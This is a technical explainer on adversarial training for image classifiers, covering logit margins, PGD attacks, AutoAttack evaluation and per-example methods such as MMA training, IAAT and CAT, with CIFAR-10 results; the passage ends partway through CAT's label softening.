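# Adversarial training that adjusts the decision boundary for individual examples

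## Margins, attacks and standard adversarial training

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning classifiers harder to fool. A network that labels ordinary photographs almost perfectly will often mislabel them after changes to their pixels too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training generates these altered images, called adversarial examples, during training and fits the network to them. The standard method attacks every training image with the same strength. Since about 2019, several groups have instead adapted the training to each image. In *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021) put some of these variants in a separate category, "adaptive" adversarial training.

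Most of this work uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, lists an ordinarily trained network whose clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, is 94.78%. Its robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under attack, is 0.0%, even though the attack can change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

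### Two kinds of margin

A classifier computes one score per class, known as a logit, and outputs the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier is tied between two classes. How far an image lies from that boundary can mean two different things, and Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, separate them carefully. For an image x with true class y, the logit margin is the true class's score minus the highest other score:

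$$\phi^y(x) = z^y(x) - \max_{y' \neq y} z^{y'}(x)$$

It is positive when the classifier is right and zero on the boundary. The margin is a distance between inputs. It is the smallest change that carries a correctly classified x onto the boundary:

$$R(x) = \min_{\hat{x}} \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_\infty \quad \text{such that} \quad \phi^y(\hat{x}) = 0$$

The symbol ∞ denotes the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a change to an image by the largest change in any pixel value. Changing one pixel by 0.1 therefore counts the same as changing every pixel by 0.1.

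A linear classifier with two inputs shows how the two margins relate. Suppose the true class's score minus the only other class's score is w·x + b, with w = (3, 1) and b = −1. At x = (0.5, 0.3), the logit margin is 1.5 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.8. To reach the boundary with the smallest ℓ∞ change, an attacker lowers both inputs by the same amount t. This reduces the score difference by 3t + t = 4t, so it reaches zero when t = 0.2, at the point (0.3, 0.1). The ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is therefore the logit margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights, 0.8/4 = 0.2. An attacker who changed only the first input would need to change it by 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

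Multiplying w and b by ten leaves the classifier's decisions, its boundary and the margin of 0.2 unchanged, but raises the logit margin from 0.8 to 8. A large logit margin therefore does not by itself mean that an image is hard to attack, and Xu and colleagues criticise methods that use it as a proxy for distance.

A deep network's boundary is curved, so the margin can't be calculated with a single division, and researchers have to search for a nearby boundary point. The distance to any such point is an upper limit on the margin, since the nearest point can't be farther away. Xu and colleagues used the Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack, which reliably found boundary points that were closer to the example than neighbouring boundary points. They judged that it took too much computation to run throughout training.

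### Training on the worst perturbation

Standard adversarial training starts from a perturbation budget ε, the largest change that an attacker may make to any pixel value. A correctly classified image whose margin is smaller than the budget is a vulnerable example, because some permitted change will flip its label. Training looks for network weights θ that do well even after the most damaging permitted change δ:

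$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \right]$$

Here L is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the examples the attack produces.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. For each image in a batch the procedure runs as follows:

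1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, holding the network's weights fixed.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α, up or down, whichever the gradient indicates will raise the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from its original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then update the network's weights on the final image with its original label.

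On CIFAR-10, the convention is ε = 8/255, with pixel values rescaled to between 0 and 1. The attack commonly takes ten steps of 2/255 each. Four steps in the same direction move a pixel from its original value to the limit set by ε, so the remaining steps can refine the perturbation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that one iteration of ten-step adversarial training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary training iteration.

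In the linear example, PGD easily finds the worst perturbation because the gradient points in the same direction everywhere, so it lowers both inputs. A budget of 0.1 reduces the score to 0.4 and leaves the classification unchanged, while a budget of 0.25 reduces it to −0.2 and flips the classification. On a curved loss surface, PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, so an attack on a deep network may fail even when an adversarial example exists within the budget.

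The quality of the search for adversarial examples matters during training too. Early versions of adversarial training used a single gradient step. Bai and colleagues report that the resulting networks had a sharply curved loss surface near the training images, where one straight step was a poor way to find adversarial examples, and that attacks with several steps still fooled them. PGD training, introduced in its standard form in 2018, became the reference method.

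The best-known modification is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the robust error into the natural error (images that the network gets wrong without any attack) and the boundary error (images that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary). The TRADES loss has a term for each. The first fits the clean image to its label, and the second penalises the difference between the network's output on the clean image and its output on the worst image within ε, which pushes the boundary away from the data. TRADES still uses the same ε for every image. A coefficient, usually written β in later work, sets the weight of the second term. A higher β is not always better. When Wu, Song and colleagues raised it from 2 to 6 on one network in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small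 Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy peaked at β = 3.

### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. The worst cases involve gradient masking, where misleading gradients make the attack fail and the apparent robustness disappears under a different kind of attack.

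Rescaling a network's logits is enough to make PGD fail. Multiplying them all by a thousand leaves the network's decisions unchanged, but pushes the probability of the predicted class so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published network for which almost every entry of the gradient vanished this way. Dividing its logits by a constant made the same attack far more effective. An improved PGD on the cross-entropy loss left this network with 79.67% accuracy, and their full set of attacks reduced that to 40.22%. Another defence kept 89.48% accuracy under the improved PGD attack but 0.00% under the full set.

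That set is AutoAttack, and it has four parts:

- A version of PGD that climbs the cross-entropy loss and chooses its own step size, halving it when progress stalls and restarting from the best point so far.
- The same search on a different loss, which divides the logit margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores (with a slightly different divisor when the attack aims at a chosen wrong class). Rescaling the logits cancels out of the ratio.
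- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores and no gradients at all.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks in the ensemble fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 deterministic models from published defences and, for all but one, found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of the models and 30 points for eight. Robustness figures from a plain PGD test are therefore best read as upper limits, especially for methods that reshape the loss or the logits of individual examples.

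AutoAttack is a fixed procedure, so researchers can fit a defence to it, deliberately or by accident. The maintainers of RobustBench therefore invite adaptive attacks, each designed against one defence, and record the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

### The state of CIFAR-10

The highest AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 75.28% in July 2026, when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 98 robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinarily trained ones. That result came from adding the MeanSparse operator to a network that Bartoldson and colleagues had already trained adversarially. An adaptive attack reduces the accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's 73.71%, so RobustBench ranks the original first. Both results date from 2024, as do the newest entries in Bunzel's snapshot. Wu and colleagues reported 74.97% for a vision transformer at a 2025 conference,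 but their model is not on the leaderboard.

| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 (budget 0.031, just under 8/255) | 84.92% | 53.08% | 53.08% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on the same network, 2024 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
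| Vision transformer of Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% | 74.97% |

The climb from 44% to about 74% came more from scale than from better treatment of individual images. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten-step attacks, the TRADES loss and a shared budget of 8/255, but added scale, including 300 million synthetic training images. Wu and colleagues also combined TRADES with synthetic data. Comparing a newer method with a baseline reveals little about the method unless the two are similar in size and data.

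Improving robustness still reduces clean accuracy. Bunzel found that the 98 models had a mean clean accuracy of 87.49% and a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. Their clean accuracy was on average 7.59 points lower than that of ordinarily trained models with the same or a closely related architecture.

Scale may not close the rest of the gap either. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from networks of different sizes that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. In a small study, they then showed people the images that AutoAttack had used to fool their best network. They estimated that roughly 10% of attacked images no longer matched their original label to human viewers. A budget of 8/255 is arguably too large for those images, because the attack has changed what they show.

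### One budget, many margins

Suppose that at some point in training one image has a margin of 2/255 and another a margin of 20/255. Standard adversarial training attacks both at 8/255.

The attack can move the image at 2/255 four times as far as needed to cross the boundary. The image can end up well inside another class's region, where the loss is large. The resulting update is aimed at moving the boundary past 8/255 all at once, which may not be possible without the network doing worse on other examples. For the image at 20/255, the same attack covers at most two fifths of the distance to the boundary. The loss is often already small, so the image contributes little to the update. Training at 8/255 also never tests the network on larger changes to this image, such as 15/255.

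The test at 8/255 is equally coarse. Raising the first image's margin from 2/255 to 7/255 would protect it against more of the weaker attacks, but would not change robust accuracy at 8/255. Such gains are visible only in the robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the attack budget.

There is still a decent case for the shared budget. A real attacker has no reason to use smaller perturbations on images near the boundary, and the benchmark applies 8/255 to all of them. Training the first image at 2/255 might make the network's task easier simply by leaving that image undefended against larger perturbations. Only measurement can settle whether a smaller budget helps a vulnerable example or leaves it undefended. Matching the budget to the margin is also difficult because the margin depends on both the image and the network. It changes with every update, so a budget that suits an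 image in one epoch may not suit it in the next.

"Individual" adjustment of the decision boundary is a slightly misleading phrase, because the trained network has one set of weights and one decision boundary for all inputs. Researchers customise only the training signal from each example. These signals add up in a shared update, and Xu and colleagues observed that one update can move the boundary away from some vulnerable examples and towards others.

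Most of the options fit into one formula, an average over the n training examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon_i} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

Standard adversarial training sets every weight c_i to 1, every budget ε_i to the same ε, and every training label ỹ_i to the true label. Other methods can vary these settings by example. They can use a larger budget for some images than for others, soften the labels of strongly attacked images so that the network learns to predict them less confidently, or give vulnerable examples more weight in the update. A method can also drop the attack loss for correctly classified examples and work on the margin directly, computing how a change in the network's parameters would affect each example's distance to the boundary.

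## Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training: attacking each example only as far as its boundary

An alternative to a shared budget is to attack each image exactly as far as the decision boundary. Ding, Sharma and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, max-margin adversarial training, in *MMA Training* (2018; published at ICLR 2020). They argued that any single budget is arbitrary because some images are intrinsically harder to defend than others.

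However, a small margin may reflect the network and its training as much as the image. Bai and colleagues point to evidence that CIFAR-10 images from different classes usually lie more than twice 8/255 apart, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust at 8/255 should exist.

### The objective

Instead of lowering the loss within a fixed budget, MMA training tries to enlarge the margins themselves:

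$$\min_\theta \Big\{ \sum_{i \in S^+} \max\{0,\; d_{\max} - R_\theta(x_i)\} \;+\; \beta \sum_{j \in S^-} L\big(f_\theta(x_j), y_j\big) \Big\}$$

S⁺ contains the images that the network currently classifies correctly, and S⁻ those it gets wrong. The loss for each image in S⁺ is a cap, d_max, minus the image's margin, or zero if the margin exceeds the cap. With a cap of 32/255, the loss is 30/255 for a margin of 2/255, 12/255 for a margin of 20/255, and zero for a margin of 40/255. The cap stops training from pushing the boundary ever farther from images whose margins already exceed it.

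A misclassified image has no margin to enlarge, so its loss is the ordinary classification loss on the unaltered image. The weight β (unrelated to the β in TRADES) balances the two sums.

### Why the nearest boundary point is enough

Gradient descent on this objective needs to know how the margin responds to a change in the network's weights. That isn't obvious, because the margin is itself the result of a search, and changing the weights moves the boundary being searched for. Ding and colleagues showed that for smooth networks and norms the gradient has a simple form. In terms of the logit margin φ, it is

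$$\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x) = k(x)\, \nabla_\theta \phi^y_\theta(\hat{x})$$

Here x̂ is the boundary point nearest to x, held fixed while taking the gradient on the right, and k(x) is a positive number that depends on how steeply φ changes at x̂. If an update raises φ at x̂, the network now classifies x̂ correctly, so the boundary has moved outwards past it. The nearest point may also slide sideways along the boundary, but a small slide barely changes the distance because x̂ was the nearest point.

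For the linear classifier in the previous section, the score was 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, the image was (0.5, 0.3), the nearest boundary point was (0.3, 0.1) and the margin was 0.2. Raising the first weight from 3 to 3.1 raises the score at the boundary point by 0.03. The score falls by 4 per unit of ℓ∞ perturbation, so the formula gives a margin increase of 0.03/4, to 0.2075. The true new margin is 0.2073. The gradient at the image would give 0.2125, overstating the increase by about 70%.

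The proof requires a unique nearest boundary point, and a network and norm that are twice differentiable around it. The ℓ∞ norm and networks built from the usual piecewise-linear units don't meet the differentiability requirement. For such networks, Ding and colleagues offer a weaker result, that some change to the weights both lowers the attack loss at x̂ and enlarges the margin.

### Searching for the shortest successful perturbation

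The algorithm finds x̂ with a modified version of PGD. It also smooths the logit margin by replacing the highest wrong score with a soft maximum over all the wrong scores, since the gradient otherwise jumps whenever a different wrong class becomes the highest-scoring one. The smoothed boundary, where the network gives the true class a probability of one half, is never farther from the image than the real boundary. The smoothed loss and cross-entropy have gradients in the same direction, so the weight update can use ordinary cross-entropy.

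For each batch, training on CIFAR-10 proceeds as follows:

1. Separate the correctly classified images from the misclassified ones.
2. Attack each correctly classified image with ten steps of PGD, using the budget ε_i stored for that image in the previous epoch.
3. Draw a line from the image through the result. If the attack changed the label, search between the two points for the boundary. Otherwise search farther out, up to 1.05 times d_max. Ten rounds of bisection, which halves the interval each time, locate the crossing.
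4. Store the distance to the crossing as the image's new ε_i.
5. If that distance is below d_max, add the boundary point to the batch with the image's original label.
6. Update the weights using the misclassified images at full weight, the correctly classified clean images at one third and the boundary points at two thirds.

Suppose an image has a stored budget of 5/255 and PGD flips its predicted label. Bisection might find the crossing at 3/255, which becomes the starting budget for the next epoch. By then the boundary may have moved out to 4/255, so the attack at 3/255 fails and the search continues outwards. Each image therefore has its own budget, which changes as the boundary moves during training. The estimate can easily be too large, because bisection searches along only one line and the boundary may be closer in another direction.

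The loss on clean images in step 6 was a late addition. Without this term, the loss was so flat around each image that it was hard to find a good direction with PGD. Adding it lowered clean accuracy from 86.11% to 84.36% and raised average robust accuracy, though one would expect extra training on clean images to do the opposite. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the steeper loss, which made the attacks during training stronger.

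### What a fixed budget does to a margin

The paper also contains an argument about what happens in standard adversarial training when an update lowers the largest attack loss within ε of an image. The attack loss here is the negative of the logit margin, so it is negative when the network classifies the image correctly, zero on the decision boundary and positive beyond it.

If ε equals the image's margin, the worst loss is zero before the update and negative afterwards. The network then classifies everything within ε correctly, so the margin has grown.

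By contrast, an image with a margin of 20/255 might have a worst loss of −3 when attacked at 8/255. After the update, an attacker has to travel at least as far as before to reach −3. An attacker passes −3 on the way to zero, so that distance is a lower bound on the margin. Training increases this lower bound, which tends to help but doesn't guarantee a larger margin.

For an image with a margin of 2/255, the same attack goes past the boundary, and the worst loss might be +5. Training then increases the distance at which the loss reaches +5. That distance is only an upper bound on the margin, so the boundary can stay at 2/255 or move closer while the training loss improves.

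The theorem assumes that the attack finds the true worst perturbation, that training uses the logit margin as its loss, and that the update lowers the worst loss for the given image. With cross-entropy, the lower-bound argument holds only approximately, for budgets no larger than the smoothed margin. The assumption about the update is the least realistic, because an update lowers the average loss over a batch and can raise the loss on individual images. So the argument establishes that a large shared budget may fail to enlarge small margins, but experiments are needed to determine whether this happens in practice.

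One experiment by Ding and colleagues fits the theory well. Standard adversarial training with a budget of 24/255 left accuracy near 10%, the level of guessing. The network did learn when they raised the budget gradually from zero over 50 epochs, so that it was less likely to exceed the margins early on. But the gradual increase may have helped for another reason. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, 2024) cites earlier work showing that large budgets shrink the gradients early in training.

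### The original CIFAR-10 experiments

Ding and colleagues used MMA to train WideResNet-28-4, a 28-layer network, with caps of 12/255, 20/255 and 32/255, and compared the results with standard adversarial training at eight fixed budgets. They attacked each network with ten runs of 100-step PGD and with the ten perturbations made for each of 31 other networks. An image counted as robust only if it survived all 320 attacks. The table gives accuracies in percent, and its last column averages robust accuracy over budgets from 4/255 to 32/255.

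| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8/255 | 85.14 | 67.73 | 46.47 | 12.33 | 1.56 | 20.03 |
| Standard, 16/255 | 68.86 | 57.99 | 46.09 | 22.73 | 7.01 | 23.21 |
| Standard, 24/255 | 10.90 | 10.60 | 10.34 | 10.00 | 9.69 | 9.83 |
| Standard, rising to 24/255 | 58.36 | 49.05 | 41.13 | 23.76 | 9.66 | 22.55 |
| MMA, cap 12/255 | 88.59 | 67.96 | 43.42 | 11.45 | 1.43 | 19.15 |
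| MMA, cap 32/255 | 84.36 | 64.82 | 47.18 | 18.91 | 4.77 | 22.51 |
| TRADES (downloaded) | 84.92 | 70.96 | 52.92 | 18.23 | 3.57 | 23.65 |

MMA's main advantage was its balance between clean and robust accuracy. With the largest cap, its average robustness came close to that of standard adversarial training with a budget of 16/255, and its clean accuracy was 15 percentage points higher. MMA was also much less sensitive to its cap than standard adversarial training was to its budget.

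At 8/255, MMA beat standard training by only 0.7 points, and a second MMA run with a different random seed scored 45.95%, below the standard network. TRADES, which uses the same budget for every example, had both higher clean accuracy and a higher average than the MMA network.

Ding and colleagues also tracked the margins of 500 training images in networks trained under the ℓ2 norm, which measures a perturbation by its Euclidean length. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05 under standard training, compared with 20.4% under MMA. They concluded that standard training "gives up" on hard images. But the standard network in this comparison used the largest ℓ2 budget they tried, 2.5, and classified only 65% of clean test images correctly, compared with 82% for the MMA network. A misclassified image has a margin of zero, so misclassification probably accounts for much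 of the difference.

Another of their measurements, on 1,000 test images, allows a fairer comparison because standard training with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 and MMA with a cap of 2.0 had almost the same clean accuracy, 83.8% and 84.2%. MMA's mean margin was slightly higher, at 1.03 against 1.01, but its lower quartile, the value below which a quarter of the margins fall, was smaller, at 0.26 against 0.30. Raising the cap to 3.0 lifted the mean to 1.09 but reduced the lower quartile to 0.21, so on these figures MMA did not help the most vulnerable images.

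### What stronger attacks found

The paper's appendix contained early evidence that the direct attacks were missing adversarial examples. At 8/255, adding perturbations made for other networks to the attacks lowered robust accuracy by only 0.02 points for the standard network but by 3.02 points for MMA with the largest cap. At 20/255, the drop for MMA was 12.41 points. Ding and colleagues doubted that gradient masking was responsible, because SPSA, an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients, had found nothing that PGD missed on 100 test images.

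Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack on the same MMA network, and its robust accuracy fell from 47.18% to 41.44%. The robust accuracy of the 2018 PGD-trained network fell only from 44.68% under Ding and colleagues' attacks to 44.04%. The MMA network was therefore less robust than the PGD-trained network under AutoAttack, although the two had different architectures.

Attacks that aim at one wrong class at a time lowered the MMA network's accuracy the most. Croce and Hein's version of PGD on their scale-free loss left the network with 50.26% accuracy when it accepted any wrong class, but 41.74% when it tried nine target classes in turn. The same change in attack changed the 2018 network's accuracy by only 1.75 points. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left the MMA network at 55.53%, so it was only weak evidence of robustness that SPSA, another gradient-free attack, failed to beat PGD.

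Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, describe one way an attack can fail like this. An attack on the logit margin tries to lower the true class's score and raise another's. If the gradient for one of these goals is much larger, the attack follows it even where the other gradient points towards a successful perturbation. They found the problem in six of 17 defences. It could plausibly explain MMA's gap, but this hasn't been established, and MMA doesn't use label smoothing, which they single out as a major cause.

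Weak attacks could do more harm in MMA training than in standard training, because MMA also uses the attack to set the budget. When PGD misses the nearest boundary point, the algorithm overestimates the margin. It then trains on a boundary point that is too far away, or drops the image from the adversarial loss because its margin appears to exceed the cap.

The reported accuracy of MMA networks trained in other settings was more reliable. Croce and Hein lowered it by only 0.09 points for a CIFAR-10 network trained under the ℓ2 norm, and by 1.19 points for one trained on MNIST, a simpler set of handwritten digits. So margin maximisation doesn't always inflate measured robustness, but it did in the setting that most later work uses.

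Later comparisons that used the same network for both methods were less favorable to MMA. Fakorede and colleagues trained both on the larger WideResNet-34-10. MMA's accuracy was 57.12% under 20-step PGD, against 56.12% for standard adversarial training, but only 44.52% against 51.92% under AutoAttack. Xu and colleagues found a similar deficit on WideResNet-28-10, 44.02% against 53.20% at 8/255, and MMA also trailed at the four other budgets they tested. These results are now dated, but because the networks were matched, differences in network size do not explain them.

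The weaker evaluation explains why MMA once looked competitive, but not why its networks were less robust. One possible reason is that MMA attacks each image only as far as its boundary. An image with a margin of 2/255 never appears in training with a perturbation of 8/255, so the network may not learn to resist one. Fakorede and colleagues draw a similar contrast between MMA, which keeps perturbed images on the boundary, and their own method, which uses budgets above 8/255 for images that seem robust. Poor margin estimates during training could also be responsible, and these experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

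### Average margins and a missing coefficient

MMA's objective gives no extra weight to small margins. It maximises the average margin, which Ding and colleagues contrast with the classical support vector machine, which in its strictest form maximises the *smallest* margin in the training set. They left maximising the smallest margin to future work. Suppose two images have margins of 2/255 and 10/255. An update that changes these to 1/255 and 13/255 improves the objective, although the more vulnerable image is now easier to attack. The cap does little to prevent this, since 32/255 is far above most margins.

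The cross-entropy loss in the actual algorithm doesn't favour small margins either. At the smoothed boundary, the true class has probability 1/2, so the loss is log 2 (about 0.69) whether the boundary point is 2/255 or 20/255 away from the example.

Xu and colleagues add that MMA doesn't properly follow the gradient of the average margin, because it treats the coefficient k(x) as a constant. For a single image this changes only the length of the step, but in a batch it changes the relative weight of each image. Say the score falls by 4 per unit of perturbation at one image's boundary point and by 40 at another's. Raising both scores by 0.04 enlarges the first margin by 0.01 and the second by only 0.001. The true gradient would give the first image ten times the weight, but MMA weights them equally. Ding and colleagues' formula for k(x) also excludes the ℓ∞ norm, for which Xu and colleagues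 later derived an exact expression.

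## IAAT and CAT: a separate attack strength and label for each example

MMA training searches for the boundary around every image. A simpler way to choose a budget for each image is to attack it, then raise the budget if the attack fails and lower it if the attack succeeds. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) built a method on this rule, usually called IAAT. The method aims to recover the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses, while keeping robustness about the same.

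### Does a large shared budget distort the boundary?

Balaji and colleagues argued that a budget of 8/255 is too large for some images. For example, a perturbation within that budget can make one CIFAR-10 training image of a bird look something like a deer. If the network learns to label everything within 8/255 of this image a bird, it will misclassify similar deer at test time.

*CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two classes of points that a straight line can separate with a margin of 1.75 on each side. Adversarial training with a budget of 1 finds nearly the right line. With a budget of 4, no line can protect every point, so training sacrifices some of them and ends with a much worse line. The paper's method, customized adversarial training (CAT), still finds a good line when its largest allowed budget is 4.

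CIFAR-10 doesn't look much like the case with the budget of 4. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured ℓ∞ distances between images of different classes. The smallest distance was 0.212 (about 54/255) between two training images and 0.220 between a test image and a training image. Both are well over twice the usual budget of 8/255, so every deer in the test set is much farther than 8/255 from any training bird. Deer-like images outside the dataset could still be that close to a bird, and the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that attacks at 8/255 do change what some images show.

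A better argument against large budgets is that they can worsen generalisation. Even if a suitable boundary exists, a network may not learn it from 50,000 images, and Yang and colleagues found large gaps between training and test accuracy for robust networks. Cheng and colleagues trained VGG-16, an older convolutional network, at budgets of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 (just under 8/255). Under attack at 0.01, all three trained networks classified more than 99% of the training images correctly, but their accuracy on test images was 69.79%, 69.06% and 66.04% respectively. Training against stronger attacks had made the network less robust to weak attacks on test images.

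### How IAAT sets each budget

A newly initialised network gets most images wrong, so nearly every attack succeeds and the per-example budgets would collapse. IAAT therefore starts with a warm-up at a shared 8/255, for five epochs on ResNet-18 and ten on the larger WideResNet-32-10. After that, it treats each image as follows in every epoch:

1. Attack the image with PGD at its stored budget plus γ. If the network still classifies it correctly, propose this larger budget.
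2. If that attack succeeds, try again at the stored budget. If the network now classifies the image correctly, propose no change.
3. If both attacks succeed, propose the stored budget minus γ.
4. Move the stored budget a fraction β of the way to the proposal.
5. Attack the image at the new budget and train on the result with the original label. If the network misclassifies the unaltered image, train on that instead.

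The fourth step is the smoothing:

$$\varepsilon_i^{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\,\varepsilon_i^{\text{old}} + \beta\,\varepsilon_i^{\text{proposed}}$$

On CIFAR-10, γ is 1.9/255 and β is 0.1, so a budget can change by at most 0.19/255 per epoch. Suppose that an easy image has a margin of 20/255 and a hard one a margin of 5/255, that neither margin changes, and that PGD finds every adversarial example. The stored budgets, in units of 1/255, then develop like this:

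| Epochs after warm-up | Easy image | Hard image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 8.19 | 7.81 |
| 2 | 8.38 | 7.62 |
| 3 | 8.57 | 7.43 |
| 16 | 11.04 | 4.96 |
| 54 | 18.26 | 4.96 |

In the first epoch, the attack on the easy image fails at 9.9, so the image's budget moves a tenth of the way from 8 to 9.9. Attacks on the hard image succeed at both 9.9 and 8, so its budget moves a tenth of the way from 8 down to 6.1. The hard image's budget settles after 16 epochs, when an attack at 4.96 fails but one at 6.86 succeeds. The easy image's budget takes 54 epochs to settle.

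In real training the margins change too, and an image's budget can lag behind its margin. If the hard image's margin grew to 6.5/255, its budget would stay at 4.96/255, because the trial attack at 6.86/255 would still succeed. Choosing the budget also takes one or two extra attacks per image in every epoch.

Balaji and colleagues found that the average budget on CIFAR-10 settled at around 11/255. Many images face stronger attacks than usual, so IAAT is not simply a weaker form of adversarial training. The images with the smallest budgets often looked ambiguous to people as well.

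### IAAT mostly improves clean accuracy

The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10. The attack is PGD at 8/255, with 1,000 steps and two random restarts. The last column is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, which is the percentage of test images that are vulnerable examples under this attack.

| Network | Training | Clean | Robust | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 83.20 | 42.36 | 40.84 |
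| ResNet-18 | IAAT, no warm-up | 89.62 | 38.08 | 51.54 |
| ResNet-18 | IAAT | 87.26 | 41.16 | 46.10 |
| WideResNet-32-10 | Standard | 86.85 | 44.84 | 42.01 |
| WideResNet-32-10 | IAAT, no warm-up | 92.62 | 41.11 | 51.51 |
| WideResNet-32-10 | IAAT | 91.34 | 46.54 | 44.80 |

Clean accuracy rose by about four points on both networks. (For the large network, Balaji and colleagues give 91.34% in their main results but 90.67% elsewhere.) Robust accuracy fell by 1.2 points on the small network and rose by 1.7 on the large one. However, the large network was less accurate against adversarial examples made for a separately trained copy of itself, at 58.20% compared with 62.77% for standard training.

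Lowering the shared budget for every example can also raise clean accuracy. Balaji and colleagues compared IAAT with networks trained at every shared budget from 1/255 to 8/255, and IAAT gave a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any of them. This is the paper's best evidence that individual budgets matter, though it relies on PGD alone.

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the tradeoff between clean accuracy and robustness to strong attacks was clearer. Compared with a standard baseline trained at 16/255, IAAT raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 50.99% to 62.71% and its accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 49.11% to 54.63%, but lowered its accuracy under attack at 16/255 from 35.82% to 22.72%.

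### How CAT sets budgets

CAT aims to set each image's budget to its margin, the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds. Every image starts with a budget of zero. Each time an image comes up in training, CAT attacks it at its current budget plus 0.005, or about 1.3/255. If the attack fails, CAT keeps the larger budget, up to a cap of 8/255. CAT also trains on the same attacked image, so unlike IAAT, it needs no extra attacks.

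An easy image reaches the cap in seven epochs. For a hard image with a fixed margin of 5/255, the first three attacks fail, which brings its budget to 3.8/255, and the fourth succeeds at 5.1/255. In the 2020 version of the paper, the budget then stayed at 3.8/255. In the version published at the IJCAI conference in 2022, Cheng and colleagues reset it to zero to encourage the network to become more robust on such images, so the hard image goes through the same four attacks over and over, at an average strength of about 3.2/255.

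### Why soften the label?

Standard adversarial training assigns the original label a probability of 1, however far the attack has moved the image. Cheng and colleagues objected that if an attack moves an image exactly onto the boundary between two classes, a good classifier should give each class a probability of 0.5. Training it to output 1 and 0 there teaches it the wrong probabilities and may move the boundary to the wrong place.

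The argument is sound for the boundary of an ideal classifier, where the image really could belong to either class. It's weaker for the boundary of a half-trained network. A picture that everyone would call a cat can sit on that boundary because the network is wrong, and in that case the network still needs to learn the original label.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that an attack can make the content of an image more ambiguous, so that the right label for the altered image is a spread of probabilities. This argument doesn't depend on the current boundary. If the true class should now have a probability of 0.9, copying the old label is like mislabelling one such image in ten. Their lower bound on this label noise grows with the attack budget when the budget is small, and is larger for images that were already ambiguous.

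They tested the idea by perturbing a set of training images once, at 16/255, and then training normally on the fixed set with the original labels. The network overfitted badly, and its test error began to rise as training went on. Random noise didn't cause this overfitting even at 80/255, which suggests that the problem is how an attack changes the image, not how much.

CAT softens the label in proportion to the budget:

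$$\tilde{y}_i = (1 - c\,\varepsilon_i)\, y_i + c\,\varepsilon_i\, u, \qquad u \sim \text{Dirichlet}(1, \dots, 1)$$

Here y_i is the original label, with probability 1 on the true class, and u is a random set of ten probabilities that add up to 1. The constant c is 10 for pixel values between 0 and 1. When the attack strength is at its cap of 8/255, the true class has an average probability of about 0.72 in the training label.

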